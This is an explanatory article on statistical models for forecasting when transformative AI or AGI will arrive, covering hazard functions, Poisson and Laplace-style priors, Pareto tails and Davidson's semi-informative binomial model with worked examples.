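# Statistical models for forecasting the timing of transformative AI

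## What the models forecast and the mathematics they share

Transformative AI (TAI) is artificial intelligence that would affect the world on a scale comparable to the industrial revolution. Researchers have built several kinds of statistical model that assign a probability to each date at which it might arrive. These models now shape expectations in research, industry and government, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the research organisation RAND (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026). Language models largely drafted the report, and its authors checked it.

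TAI has never been developed, so modellers can't estimate its timing from past frequency alone. An insurer can estimate how often houses burn down by dividing the number of fires by the number of houses and years observed. Researchers usually date the field of AI to a meeting at Dartmouth in 1956, and *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson, 2021) counts 64 years of effort from then to 2020 without success. Dividing zero successes by 64 years gives a rate of zero, which would mean that TAI is impossible, but 64 failures don't justify that conclusion. Modellers therefore have to add other information, such as a judgement about how long comparable technologies took or a measured trend in something on which AI progress depends. The missing record also makes the forecasts hard to check. As Sarma and colleagues point out, the field has no resolved forecasts to show whether events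 given a 20% chance happen about one time in five.

### Three milestones

TAI is defined by its effects, which modellers often make measurable with a threshold such as a tenfold acceleration of economic growth. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a human. Definitions of AGI differ in details that can matter. Davidson, for example, also requires that the system cost no more than a human doing the same work.

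The automated coder (AC) is a narrower milestone from the *AI Futures Model* (2025), a simulation built by a group of forecasters called the AI Futures Project. If a leading AI company had an AC, it would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. For the simulation, the group defined an AC more exactly as an AI that, if placed in a present-day company and run on 5% of its computing power, would get as much coding done alone as the company's human coders would without AI.

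A forecaster's median is the date by which they think a milestone is as likely as not to have arrived, and medians for different milestones are not directly comparable. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gives medians for the AC from two of the group's members, mid-2028 for Daniel Kokotajlo and mid-2030 for Eli Lifland. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, by Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), reports a median of 2052 from Ajeya Cotra's 2020 study of the computing power that TAI would need. Much of this gap of more than twenty years may not reflect disagreement, because the later forecasts draw on nearly six more years of evidence and an AI company could dispense with its programmers well before growth in the wider economy changed. Definitions alone can move a median by decades. AI researchers surveyed in 2023 gave 2047 for machines that outperform humans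 at every task and 2116 for the full automation of every occupation.

The gap between milestones is also uncertain. In December 2025 Lifland gave a 60% chance that superintelligence, meaning AI far better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks, would arrive less than three years after the AC. Medians do not generally add, so adding the median gap to the median date for the AC may not give the median date for superintelligence.

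Sarma and colleagues distinguish three dates: when a capability first exists, probably inside the company that built it; when it reaches ordinary products; and when it measurably affects society. The AC belongs to the first date and TAI to the last. Electrification took two to four decades to raise productivity across American manufacturing. But software spreads much faster than electric motors did, and a capable AI might help speed up its own adoption.

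The same label can also change meaning over time. Cotra's median for TAI moved from 2052 to 2040 between 2020 and 2022, and a review of timeline models by Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, attributes part of the change to a less demanding definition of TAI. Forecasts also differ in the conditions they assume. In a later update, from 2026, the AI Futures Project made explicit that its dates assume progress as fast as is technically feasible, without government intervention to slow it. Allowing for the possibility of such intervention would give a later date.

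### Survival and hazard

Once the milestone is defined, the same few functions describe any forecast of its date. Let T be the number of years from now until it arrives. The probability of arrival by time t is F(t) = P(T ≤ t). The survival function, S(t) = 1 − F(t), is the probability that the milestone has not arrived by then. S(t) starts at 1 and never rises. If the milestone may be impossible, S(t) levels off above zero, at the probability that it never arrives. Davidson's central estimate gives impossibility an initial weight of 10%. The median is the time at which S(t) reaches one half.

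The hazard rate h(t) is the probability per unit of time that the event happens now, given that it has not happened yet. Over a short interval dt the survival function loses a share h(t)dt of whatever is left of it, so that

dS/dt = −h(t) S(t).

Dividing by S(t) turns the left-hand side into the rate of change of the logarithm of S(t). Adding up those changes from time 0, when S = 1, gives the link between the two functions:

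S(t) = exp(−∫₀ᵗ h(u) du).

If the hazard is a constant 3% a year, its integral over ten years is 0.03 × 10 = 0.3. Since exp(−0.3) is about 0.74, the chance of arrival within ten years is about 26%. This is less than 30% because each later year's 3% applies only to cases with no arrival in the earlier years. The median wait is the time t at which 0.03t equals the natural logarithm of 2 (about 0.693), or roughly 23 years. The average wait is longer, about 33 years, because a minority of very late arrivals raises it.

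The formula also gives the hazard that a forecast implies. Cotra's 2020 study gave a 15% chance of TAI by 2036 and a median of 2052. Survival in this forecast falls from 1 to 0.85 between 2020 and 2036, and to 0.50 by 2052. The average hazard is −ln(0.85)/16, or about 1.0% a year, in the first period and ln(0.85/0.50)/16, or about 3.3% a year, in the second. Davidson's central estimate of 8% for AGI by 2036 implies about 0.5% a year from 2021 on. TAI and AGI are different milestones, so these hazards do not estimate the same quantity, but the conversion expresses forecasts from very different methods in the same unit.

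All these probabilities hold only as long as the event has not happened. When time s arrives without it, the forecast for a later time t becomes

P(T ≤ t | T > s) = 1 − S(t)/S(s).

Cotra's 2020 figures put the chance of TAI at 15% by 2036 and 50% by 2052. If TAI has not arrived by 2036, the chance of its arrival by 2052 falls to 1 − 0.50/0.85, or about 41%. This change accounts only for TAI not having arrived; any other news from those sixteen years would require a further revision. If the hazard is instead known to be a constant 3% a year, the median is 23 years away at the start and still 23 years away after ten years without TAI, because the time already waited does not change the chance of arrival in the years ahead.

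### Rates, trials and thresholds

Models of random arrival start from the hazard, usually by assuming a Poisson process, in which events arrive at random and independently of one another at an average rate λ. The wait for the first event then has the survival function exp(−λt), as in the example above. Choosing λ is hard for an event that has never occurred, and one way is to estimate it from a wider class of events that have. Epoch AI describes one such model, built on work by the economist Robin Hanson, that uses the few historical shifts to a much more productive kind of economy. It measures the waits between them in doublings of economic output. Replacing the exponential distribution of waits with a Pareto distribution, which gives extremely long waits more probability, makes the expected date much later. The forecaster must then judge separately whether the next shift will come from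 AI.

Trial models divide the wait into a series of attempts. Each is a Bernoulli trial, which succeeds with a given probability p and otherwise fails, so the chance that n trials all fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. With p = 3% and one trial a year, the probability of ten straight failures is 0.97¹⁰, or about 0.74, almost exactly the constant-hazard result. The two forms converge as the trials become smaller and more numerous. Research is not a series of independent trials, since laboratories build on what they have already done, and Davidson concedes that the picture is unrealistic. But he argues that the trials only generate a probability distribution over the total effort that AGI will require, that this distribution can be judged on its own merits, and that the choice of inputs affects the answer more than the choice of distribution does.

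What counts as a trial is a more consequential choice. Exposure is the quantity in which a model counts opportunities for success. It can be calendar years, but Davidson also defines trials as percentage increases in the total number of researcher-years worked, or in the computing power used to develop the largest AI systems. If E(t) is the exposure accumulated by time t, and each unit of it carries the same small chance λ, the hazard per year is

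h(t) = λ × dE/dt.

If exposure grows twice as fast in a given year, the hazard for that year doubles. Growth in computing power can raise the hazard in this way.

Threshold models follow a growing quantity X(t) and place arrival at the moment it reaches a required level θ, rather than treating arrival as a random event that could happen in any year. Cotra used the computing power that developers could devote to training an AI system, and based the required level on estimates about the human brain. The AI Futures Project began from the length of software tasks that AI systems can complete. A threshold model still has a survival function S(t) as long as θ is uncertain. If the path of X is known and always rises, S(t) is the probability that θ is greater than X(t). The implied hazard is high while X passes through the range where the forecaster expects θ to lie, and it can fall again if X passes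 that range without transformative AI having arrived.

Several of these models measure computing power in the same way. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI system, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). The numbers are so large that modellers count in orders of magnitude (OOMs), each a factor of ten. Effective compute also accounts for better algorithms, which get the same result from fewer operations. It is training compute multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since a reference year. For example, a system trained on 10²⁵ FLOP with algorithms ten times as efficient as those of the reference year has an effective compute of 10²⁶ FLOP.

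Shah and colleagues collected estimates of both parts of effective compute. The training compute of the largest systems grew about fourfold a year between 2010 and 2024, or 0.60 OOMs a year. For language models, the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, which adds another 0.45 OOMs a year. Together they make slightly more than one OOM of effective compute a year. This total is less certain than it looks because the efficiency gain depends on how capability is measured, and a different benchmark can give a different gain. The AI Futures Project, whose own model relies on effective compute, acknowledges this dependence and adds that a single figure for training compute is becoming a less reliable guide to what a system can do.

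### Chance and ignorance

The dates in these forecasts are spread out because of two kinds of uncertainty. The first is chance within a model. Even someone who knew for certain that the hazard was 3% a year could not predict the year in which transformative AI would arrive. The second is uncertainty about the model's parameters. Davidson, for instance, assumes that the probability of success per trial is constant but unknown, so he puts a probability distribution over it.

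Suppose a forecaster thinks the hazard is equally likely to be 1% or 5% a year. The average hazard is 3%, but the forecast differs from one based on a known 3% hazard, because the forecaster must average the survival functions for the two possible hazards.

| | Hazard known to be 3% a year | Hazard either 1% or 5% a year, equally likely |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of arrival within 10 years | 26% | 24% |
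| Chance of arrival within 50 years | 78% | 66% |
| Median | 23 years | 28 years |
| Time by which arrival is 90% likely | 77 years | 161 years |

Not knowing the hazard hardly changes the forecast over ten years, but it matters a great deal in the tail, because the longest waits come almost entirely from the possibility that the hazard is 1%. Uncertainty about the hazard also changes with evidence. Ten years without arrival are more probable if the hazard is 1%, so they raise the probability of that hazard from 50% to about 60% and lower the forecaster's expected hazard from 3% to 2.6% a year. If the hazard were known to be 3%, the same ten years would not change the expected hazard.

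In a simple threshold model, almost all the uncertainty comes from not knowing the path and the requirement, which together fix the date. If effective compute grows by one OOM a year, an error of five OOMs in the requirement moves the date by five years. Modellers usually turn this uncertainty into a distribution by drawing values for the unknown parameters thousands of times and calculating the date for each draw. The distribution covers only the parameters that the modeller included. Lifland moved his median for the AC from late 2030 to mid-2032, and his 90th percentile from 2062 to 2085, to allow for flaws in the AI Futures Project's model and for possible shortages of training data, which the model left out. He made those adjustments by judgement, without a formula.

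In 1970 the statistician I. J. Good made an early threshold forecast. He took an estimate of the number of neurons in the human brain, assumed that electronic components would keep shrinking, and projected a machine of roughly human ability for 1993, give or take ten years. That range might have covered an error in the pace of miniaturisation, but it made little allowance for the possibility that matching the brain's neuron count was the wrong requirement.

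## A Poisson process with an unknown constant rate

The simplest statistical model starts from the year in which serious work on the milestone began and the fact that nobody has reached it since. It also needs a prior, meaning the probabilities that the forecaster gave to different rates of arrival before counting any years of failure. It doesn't use an estimate of the brain's size or a trend in electronics, both of which I. J. Good needed to forecast a date. Researchers have mostly applied the model to AGI, but the formulas are the same for any milestone.

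### A known rate

If AGI arrives by a Poisson process with a known rate λ, the waiting time is exponential. This distribution is memoryless, meaning that the years already spent waiting don't change the chance of arrival in the years ahead, as with the constant 3% hazard earlier. That is a poor fit for technology, though it suits a radioactive atom, which is no more likely to decay after a thousand years than on the day it formed. Davidson points out that a forecaster who began with a fixed 1-in-300 annual chance of AGI would still hold to it after 10,000 years of failed effort. Most people would have concluded long before then that the problem was harder than they had thought. For failure to count as evidence, the model has to treat λ as unknown.

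### An unknown rate

The usual prior for λ is a gamma distribution, mainly because it keeps the algebra simple. It gives each possible rate a probability density proportional to

λᵛ⁻¹ exp(−bλ),

where v is a plain number that sets the shape and b is a number of years. The average rate under this prior is v/b. A forecaster who chooses v and b reasons roughly as though they had already watched for b years and seen v arrivals, which is why v goes by the name of virtual successes.

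Now suppose T years pass without AGI. If the rate is λ, the probability of such a run is exp(−λT). Bayes' rule says to multiply the prior by this probability, which gives a density proportional to

λᵛ⁻¹ exp(−(b + T)λ).

This is another gamma distribution, with b + T in place of b. The constant (b + T)ᵛ / Γ(v) makes its total probability equal 1, where Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to non-integers.

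For any given λ the chance of a further t years without arrival is exp(−λt). Averaging that over the updated distribution gives

P(no arrival in the next t years) = [(b + T)ᵛ / Γ(v)] × ∫ λᵛ⁻¹ exp(−(b + T + t)λ) dλ,

with the integral running over all positive rates. Substituting u = (b + T + t)λ turns the integral into Γ(v) / (b + T + t)ᵛ. The gamma functions cancel, which leaves

P(no arrival in the next t years) = ((b + T) / (b + T + t))ᵛ.

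The expected hazard after T years of failure is v/(b + T), which falls every year. With v = 1 and b = 0, it is 10% a year after ten years and 1% a year after a hundred. The true rate is constant in this model, so AGI is not becoming harder to build. Only the forecaster's estimate changes, as it did with the two possible hazards of 1% and 5%. Toby Ord's *The Lindy Effect* (2023), which studies why things that have lasted a long time often last longer still, describes this as a change in the observer and not in the object.

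Very long waits are also far more probable than under an exponential distribution. When t is large, the chance of still waiting shrinks in proportion to 1/tᵛ, which is a power law. The remaining wait follows a Lomax distribution. If b = 0, the total wait since the start follows the closely related Pareto distribution.

The median remaining wait is (b + T)(2^(1/v) − 1) years. The mean is (b + T)/(v − 1) years if v is greater than 1, and infinite if v is 1 or less. The mean becomes infinite because the small probabilities of enormous waits don't shrink fast enough for the average to converge. This does not imply that AGI will never arrive. Ord warns that such an average depends entirely on durations far beyond any evidence, and the median or the 90th percentile is a safer summary.

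The long tail requires a prior that allows rates arbitrarily close to zero, but the prior need not be a gamma distribution. Ord gets a power law with exponent 1 from a uniform prior between zero and some maximum rate. If a forecaster is certain that the rate is at least, say, 0.5% a year, their expected hazard never falls below 0.5% and the tail of their forecast eventually becomes exponential.

### Laplace's rule and the length of a trial

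The same reasoning is about two centuries old in a version that uses separate trials. Pierre-Simon Laplace asked how likely the sun is to fail to rise tomorrow, given that it has risen on every day so far. He treated each day as a trial with the same unknown probability and took every value of that probability between 0 and 1 to be equally likely at the start. After n trials without the event, his rule of succession gives a chance of 1/(n + 2) that it happens on the next one. The chance that it fails to happen in any of the next m trials is

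(n + 1)/(n + 2) × (n + 2)/(n + 3) × … × (n + m)/(n + m + 1) = (n + 1)/(n + m + 1).

Davidson treats each of the 64 years from 1956 to 2020 as one trial, and gets a probability of 1/66 that AGI arrives in the following year and about 20% that it does so by 2036.

Laplace's rule of succession gives implausibly high probabilities at the start of the record. Before any trial has taken place, it gives the next trial a 1/2 chance of success, so a forecaster using yearly trials in 1956 would have given AGI a 50% chance of arriving within a year and a 91% chance within ten years. These figures also depend on the length of a trial, which is arbitrary. Davidson finds that two-year trials lower the ten-year figure to 83% and monthly trials raise it to 99%.

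*A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule* (Sevilla and Erdil, 2022) illustrates the problem with two seismologists whose region has gone a decade without an earthquake. One counts the decade as a single trial and puts the chance of a quake in the next decade at 1/3. Her assistant counts ten yearly trials and gets 10/21, or about 48%. They disagree because they unknowingly started from different priors. Before looking at the record, the seismologist had given a quiet decade a probability of 1/2, and her assistant had given it 1/11.

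To remove the dependence, Sevilla and Erdil look for a prior over the Poisson rate that gives the same answers in any unit of time. Only a density proportional to 1/λ does so, which corresponds to a gamma prior with v = 0 and b = 0. After S arrivals in T years, it puts the chance of none in the next t years at (1 + t/T)⁻ˢ. For S = 0 that chance is 1 however large t is, the same useless answer as dividing zero successes by the years of effort. They therefore add one virtual success, which gives

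P(no arrival in the next t years) = 1/(1 + t/T) = T/(T + t).

This is the general formula with v = 1 and b = 0. They support the extra success in two ways. First, if the seismologists divide their quiet decade into N trials, Laplace's rule gives a probability of (N + 1)/(2N + 1) for another quiet decade. As the trials become shorter, this approaches 1/2, the value the new formula gives. Second, they use a simplified form of Solomonoff induction, a theory of prediction that favours hypotheses that short computer programs can express. They consider only programs that print k zeros and then ones for ever, weighting each in proportion to 1/k². After a long run of zeros, the probability that the run at least doubles is again 1/2.

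Both derivations assume that the event will happen eventually. Sevilla and Erdil also concede that the virtual success makes low rates artificially unlikely, so the rule gives poor guidance on an event that people had good reason to expect only after a long wait, and AGI may well be such an event.

### The case for a Pareto distribution

Fallenstein and Mennen (2013), in *Predicting AGI*, reached the same family of curves, partly by dimensional analysis. In one version of that argument, the only length of time a forecaster knows is the T years that have already passed. Their probabilities can then depend on future dates only as multiples of T, since otherwise the answer would change with the unit of time. Let G(x) be the chance that the total wait exceeds x times the time elapsed so far. To last from T to 6T, the wait must first last from T to 2T and then from 2T to three times that, so G(6)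 = G(2) × G(3). The same holds for any pair of multiples, and the only steadily falling functions with this property are powers, G(x) = x^(−α). This is the Pareto distribution, with α in the role of v.

Dimensional analysis does not determine α. Fallenstein and Mennen also argue from Laplace's rule with an unknown hazard, which gives α = 1, and from stable distributions, which keep their shape when one adds independent draws from them and which, except for the normal distribution, have power-law tails. Davidson credits them with a further argument against the normal distribution, whose tail falls so steeply that each additional century of failure would make a forecaster more confident of success in the following year.

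Fallenstein and Mennen forecast when researchers will have a clear idea of how much further progress AGI requires, the point at which AI will "start taxiing to the runway", rather than when AGI will arrive. This makes the model easier to defend. A forecaster who sees none of the expected precursors of AGI can rule it out for next year, whatever the formula gives, but may have no such grounds for ruling out the first clear precursor. Davidson recommends the same approach for other events that would have clear precursors, such as the colonisation of Mars.

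*New Paper* (2013), an announcement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, quotes Fallenstein and Mennen's conclusion that a Pareto distribution calls for much more emphasis on short-term strategies than a less skewed distribution with the same median. If the median is 70 years away, a Pareto distribution with α = 1 puts 12.5% of its probability on the next ten years, while a normal distribution with the same median and a standard deviation of 25 years puts less than 1% there.

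The astrophysicist Richard Gott derived the same curve without mentioning rates. If the present is a random moment in something's life, there is a 95% chance that it falls within the middle 95% of that life, in which case the time remaining is between 1/39 and 39 times the time elapsed. Gott tested this on the 44 Broadway plays running on the day his paper came out in 1993. Ord reports that 42 had closed by 2016, all within the predicted range.

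For a wait of 70 years, the range runs from under two years to 2,730 years, so a forecast can be reliable but uninformative. Ord gives the example of guessing that everyone will live as long again as they already have. The guesses will be too high as often as too low, but they will usually be far off because people age. The present also may not be a random moment in the wait for AGI. People probably ask when it will arrive more often when AI is advancing quickly, and if so, they ask disproportionately near the end of the wait.

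### Seventy years without AGI

If we count from the Dartmouth meeting of 1956 and assume that AGI has not arrived, T = 70 years in 2026. With v = 1 and b = 0, the chance of AGI in the next ten years is 10/80, or 12.5%. The median wait is another 70 years, which puts the median date in 2096, and each further year without AGI moves that date two years later. The chance that AGI has arrived reaches 90% after a wait of 630 years. If the rate were known to be exactly 1/70 per year, the chance for the next ten years would be similar, about 13%, but the median wait would be 49 years and the chance would reach 90% after 161 years.

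By this stage the length of a trial hardly matters, and the start date matters much more. Laplace's rule gives a 12.3% chance for the next ten years with yearly trials and 12.5% with monthly ones.

| Start of the count | Years of failure by 2026 | Chance in the next ten years | Median date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1800, during the industrial revolution | 226 | 4.2% | 2252 |
| 1956, the Dartmouth meeting | 70 | 12.5% | 2096 |
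| 2000, when enough computing power to run a human brain became affordable | 26 | 27.8% | 2052 |
| 2020, as an extreme case | 6 | 62.5% | 2032 |

Davidson tried the first three dates with Laplace's yearly rule, and his probabilities of AGI by 2036, as of 2020, ranged from 7% to 43%. The row for 2020 shows why Sevilla and Erdil advise against the formula when the record is much shorter than the forecast period. With such a short record of failure, the answer depends almost entirely on the prior.

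In a later essay, *Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession*, Davidson suggests starting the count when the event first became much more likely. For the collapse of a building, that is the year it was built. AGI has no such obvious date, so he recommends averaging over several plausible ones. Equal weights on 1800, 1956 and 2000 give about a 15% chance of AGI in the next ten years.

The prior also affects the forecast. With the 1956 start, v = 0.5 gives a 6.5% chance of AGI in the next ten years and a median wait of 210 years, while v = 2 gives 23.4% and 29 years. Keeping v = 1 but setting b to 100 years, which implies a chance of about 1% in the first year of effort, gives 5.6% and 170 years. Allowing for the possibility that AGI is impossible has a smaller effect. If the forecaster now assigns a 10% probability to impossibility, the original 12.5% falls to about 11% and the median wait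 rises from 70 years to 87.5.

The rate may not be constant. One reader, commenting on *Grokking semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, objected that constant odds might hold over a period as short as Edison's experiments, but not over the whole history of attempts to make something. Ord's analysis partly addresses this objection. If the hazard rises as a power of time and only its scale is unknown, the tail is still a power law, but with a larger exponent. A hazard that has grown in proportion to the years since 1956 would have an exponent of 2, so the ten-year chance would be 23.4%, nearly double the constant-rate figure. If the hazard grows exponentially, the tail is no longer a power law, and the simple model is a poor guide even to the general shape of the forecast.

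### Progress that the model ignores

The main objection to the model is that it ignores what AI can do. It would give a 12.5% chance of AGI in the next ten years whether or not the best systems of 2026 could write software. Davidson accepted in 2021 that this made his near-term probabilities too high, because the systems of the time were so far from AGI. The same omission could now make them too low. The AI Futures Project's forecasters expect an automated coder within a few years. That is a lesser milestone than AGI, but progress towards it is relevant evidence that the model leaves out.

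The standard reply is that the model supplies only a prior. Davidson asks what someone should believe if they went into isolation in 1956 and have since heard only about the resources going into AI research and that AGI has not arrived. The model in this section uses even less information, since its only input is the passing of time. Forecasters can then use Bayes' rule to update the prior on evidence about capabilities. For example, a 12.5% chance of AGI within ten years is odds of 1 to 7. If the progress visible in 2026 is seven times as likely if AGI arrives in that period as if it does not, the chance rises to 50%. If the progress is one-fifth as likely, the chance drops to about 3%.

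The reply is fair, but accepting it removes most of the reason to treat the model as a forecast. Nobody has a formula for how strongly the evidence about capabilities points either way, and a plausible disagreement about that changes the answer more than any choice of start date between 1800 and 2000.

It also leaves a fault in the prior. With b = 0, the formula gives no chance of getting through the first year of research without AGI, and after one year of failure it gives a 50% chance of success in the next. People in 1956 already knew that ambitious research projects seldom succeed that fast. Issawiki's *Laplace's rule of succession argument for AI timelines* offers the partial defence that someone who had never seen a building could reasonably use such a rule to guess how long one would stand, since any other method would also go wrong with so little data. But forecasters of AGI have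 seen many other technologies take decades.

Davidson accepts Laplace's rule where the record of failure outweighs whatever people knew at the start. His example is Christianity, whose 2,000-year history is the main reason to expect it to continue. Seventy years of AI research are too few to outweigh the prior, as the fall from 12.5% to 5.6% with b = 100 shows. He therefore sets the first-trial probability, the chance of success in the first year of effort, from the record of comparable technologies.

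## Yearly trials with an informed prior: the binomial model

Davidson calls a prior of this kind semi-informative, in contrast to Laplace's uniform prior, which is uninformative. It draws on common sense and on how long other technologies took, but not on what AI systems can do. In the simplest version, each calendar year of AI research is a trial with the same unknown chance of success. For any fixed chance, the number of successes in a given number of trials follows a binomial distribution, which gives the model its name.

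The forecaster chooses four inputs: the first-trial probability, the number of virtual successes, the regime start-time (the date from which failures count as evidence) and the trial definition (here, a calendar year). Laplace's rule, as Davidson applied it to AI, is the special case with a first-trial probability of 1/2, one virtual success and a start in 1956.

### From a beta prior to a waiting time

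Let p be the unknown chance that a trial succeeds. The prior for p is a beta distribution, which covers the values between 0 and 1 and gives each a density proportional to

pᵛ⁻¹ (1 − p)ʷ⁻¹.

As in the gamma prior, v is the number of virtual successes, and w is the number of virtual failures. The average of p, which is also the first-trial probability, is v/(v + w), the share of virtual trials that succeeded. If this probability is 1/N, then v + w = Nv. With N = 300 and v = 1, for example, the forecaster starts from one virtual success and 299 virtual failures.

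Now suppose that n real trials fail. For a given p, the probability of such a run is (1 − p)ⁿ. Multiplying the prior by this probability, as Bayes' rule requires, gives another beta distribution with w + n in place of w. Its average is the updated chance that the next trial succeeds:

v/(v + w + n) = v/(Nv + n) = 1/(N + n/v).

The denominator, N + n/v, measures how hard AGI looks after the failures so far. N comes from the prior and n/v from the failures. While n/v is much smaller than N, the estimate stays close to the first-trial probability. Once n/v is much larger than N, the estimate is close to v/n and the prior has little effect on it.

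To get a date, the forecaster multiplies the chances of failure in successive trials. The chance that the first n trials all fail is

w/(v + w) × (w + 1)/(v + w + 1) × … × (w + n − 1)/(v + w + n − 1).

If v = 1, each denominator cancels the next numerator. Since w is then N − 1, what remains is

P(first n trials fail) = (N − 1)/(N − 1 + n).

Subtracting this from the same expression for n − 1 trials gives the chance that the first success comes on trial n:

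(N − 1)/[(N + n − 2)(N + n − 1)].

The wait for the first success follows a beta-geometric distribution. A geometric distribution describes this wait when p is a known constant, and the beta-geometric averages over the possible values of p. With v = 1, the chance of at least one success reaches 50% after N − 1 trials.

The distribution has a long tail. With N = 300 and v = 1, there is a 20% chance that AGI takes more than 1,200 years of effort and a 3% chance that it takes more than 10,000. With v = 0.5, those figures rise to 33% and 12%. The distribution therefore suits forecasters who have no end date in mind, and Davidson recommends other distributions for those who are confident in one. For example, someone in 1956 who was 90% sure that AGI would take at most 100 years would, with one virtual success, have to put half of all the probability on the first 11 years.

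### Sixty-four failures, then seventy

Davidson's central case for yearly trials has N = 300, v = 1 and a start in 1956, so there were 64 failures by the end of 2020. The chance of success in 2021 was then 1/364. The chance that all sixteen trials from 2021 to 2036 fail is

(299 + 64)/(299 + 64 + 16) = 363/379,

or about 0.958, which leaves a 4.2% chance of AGI by 2036.

If AGI has not arrived by the end of 2026, the count of failures will be 70 and ten trials will remain through 2036. The chance that they all fail is 369/379, or about 0.974, so the chance of AGI by 2036 falls to 2.6%. Nearly all of this fall comes from the shorter period. The six additional failures after 2020 lower the chance of AGI within ten years only from 2.7% to 2.6%.

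The Poisson formula gives the same answer. With one virtual success, the chance of no arrival in the next t years is (b + T)/(b + T + t), where T is the number of years without success. Setting b = 299, T = 70 and t = 10 gives 369/379. The two models agree exactly over whole years when v = 1 and b = N − 1. A first-trial probability of 1/300 therefore has the same effect as 299 extra years of failure.

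The match also makes the forecast independent of the length of a trial. If a forecaster switches from yearly to monthly trials and multiplies the 299 virtual failures by twelve, every probability stays the same. Laplace's rule lacks this property because it sets N at 2 for a trial of any length.

That value of N also explains Laplace's 91% chance of success within ten years, because with v = 1 the probability of ten straight failures is only 1/11. The Jeffreys prior, another common uninformative choice, has the same N but v = 0.5, and gives 82%. With N = 300 and v = 1, the chance is 3.2%, which is much more sensible for a new field with a very ambitious aim.

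The table applies the formula to a range of first-trial probabilities, with one virtual success and a start in 1956.

| First-trial probability | AGI by 2036, as of the end of 2020 | AGI by 2036, as of the end of 2026 | Median date, as of the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 20% | 12.3% | 2097 |
| 1/50 | 12% | 7.8% | 2145 |
| 1/100 | 8.9% | 5.6% | 2195 |
| 1/300 | 4.2% | 2.6% | 2395 |
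| 1/1000 | 1.5% | 0.9% | 3095 |
| 1/3000 | 0.5% | 0.3% | 5095 |

### Choosing the first-trial probability

Davidson estimates N from reference classes, groups of projects or events that resemble the development of AGI in some respect. He considers the most informative class to be ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field is explicitly trying to build. He lists 11 past successes, which took a median of 75 years. Because this list leaves out fields that failed, he conservatively estimates a 25% chance of success within 100 years, or a first-trial probability of 1/300. An optimistic estimate, 50% within 50 years, gives about 1/50. He also argues that a field with this record should be given at least a 3% chance within a century, which sets a lower limit of about 1/3000.

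A second reference class is technologies that transform work and society. Davidson assumes that history has seen two of them and that the chance of another in any year is proportional to that year's technological progress, which gives 1/130. This is an upper limit because the chance of AGI can't exceed the chance of some transformative technology appearing. He finds this class only somewhat informative, since perhaps nothing in history has had an impact comparable to AGI's.

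The reference class with the best data is mathematical conjectures. The research group AI Impacts studied how long notable conjectures stay open and found that an unsolved one has about a 1/170 chance of being solved in the next year of research. But proving a theorem may have little in common with building AGI, and Davidson gives this class the least weight.

His remaining class is a check on the others. A reader commenting on *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines* noted that the same prior should work for other technologies in the same reference classes, such as mind reading, fully immersive virtual reality and accurate forecasts more than ten years ahead. If the method makes all of them likely, it is flawed. Davidson supposes that scientists are working on ten transformative technologies and that, on average, fewer than 0.5 of them will arrive in a decade, which gives an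 upper limit of 1/100. Lowering the expected number to 0.25 gives 1/300. The formula produces roughly similar numbers. If all ten fields had failed for as long as AI had by 2020, the expected number of arrivals in the next decade would be 0.58 with N = 100 and 0.27 with N = 300.

He settles on a first-trial probability between 1/1000 and 1/100, with 1/300 as his central estimate, "perhaps higher". (Epoch AI's explainer, *Grokking semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, gives this probability as 4%, but that is roughly the resulting chance of AGI by 2036.) He also avoids high values because they would make past failures count too heavily as evidence that AGI is impossible. If a forecaster initially gave impossibility a 20% chance, the failures up to 2020 would raise it to 67% with a first-trial probability of 1/10, but only to 23% with 1/300. The 67% figure seems far too strong a conclusion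 from 64 years of research.

Davidson describes all these arguments as fairly weak and thinks a reasonable person could differ from his numbers by a factor of three or more. The choice of classes is also open to dispute. His reviewers suggested others, including hard business problems and wild ancient ambitions such as immortality, turning lead into gold and flying to the moon. Only flying to the moon has succeeded in the form people hoped for, so a forecaster who took that class seriously would probably choose a much larger N. *Review of “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2020) opens with a complaint about mathematical papers that make readers dig for their key assumptions. The key assumption in this model is N. Raising it from 100 to 1,000 cuts the chance of AGI by 2036 to about a sixth of its value, and the available data can't rule out either N.

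### How much the other inputs matter

The start date and the number of virtual successes affect the forecast only by changing how much weight past failures receive. When the first-trial probability is low, those failures were unsurprising and carry little weight anyway. Davidson illustrates this with a traveller who arrives in an unfamiliar country and sees no rain for ten days. If the traveller's initial estimate of the daily chance of rain was 1/2, it falls to 1/12, whereas an initial estimate of 1/50 falls only to 1/60.

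Davidson chooses v, the number of virtual successes, by asking what size of update seems reasonable. Suppose the first-trial probability is 1/100. With v = 0.1, fifty failures cut the estimated annual chance to 1/600, which seems too large a drop because fifty failures were not very unlikely to begin with. With v = 10, even a hundred failures only lower it to 1/110, which seems too small a drop. With v = 1, it falls to 1/150 after fifty failures and 1/200 after a hundred. He prefers values between 0.5 and 1. In the central case, varying v within that range only moves the estimated chance of AGI between 2020 and 2036 from 3.6% to 4.2%.

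Alan Hájek and Jeremy Strasser, two academics who reviewed Davidson's report, tied the number of virtual successes to the reference classes. If AGI clearly belonged to one class whose members were all about equally hard, the forecaster could be confident about p and use many virtual successes. But AGI is only loosely linked to several classes that differ widely in difficulty, which favours using few.

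Another academic reviewer objected to expressing this uncertainty as a single probability. A coin known to be fair and a coin of unknown bias both have a 1/2 chance of landing heads, yet people may have reason to treat them differently. The beta prior records part of the difference, since a forecaster with a large v changes their mind more slowly than one with a small v, but a single figure such as "2.6% by 2036" omits this information. The reviewer preferred to keep a set of weighted distributions and choose the action with the smallest worst-case regret.

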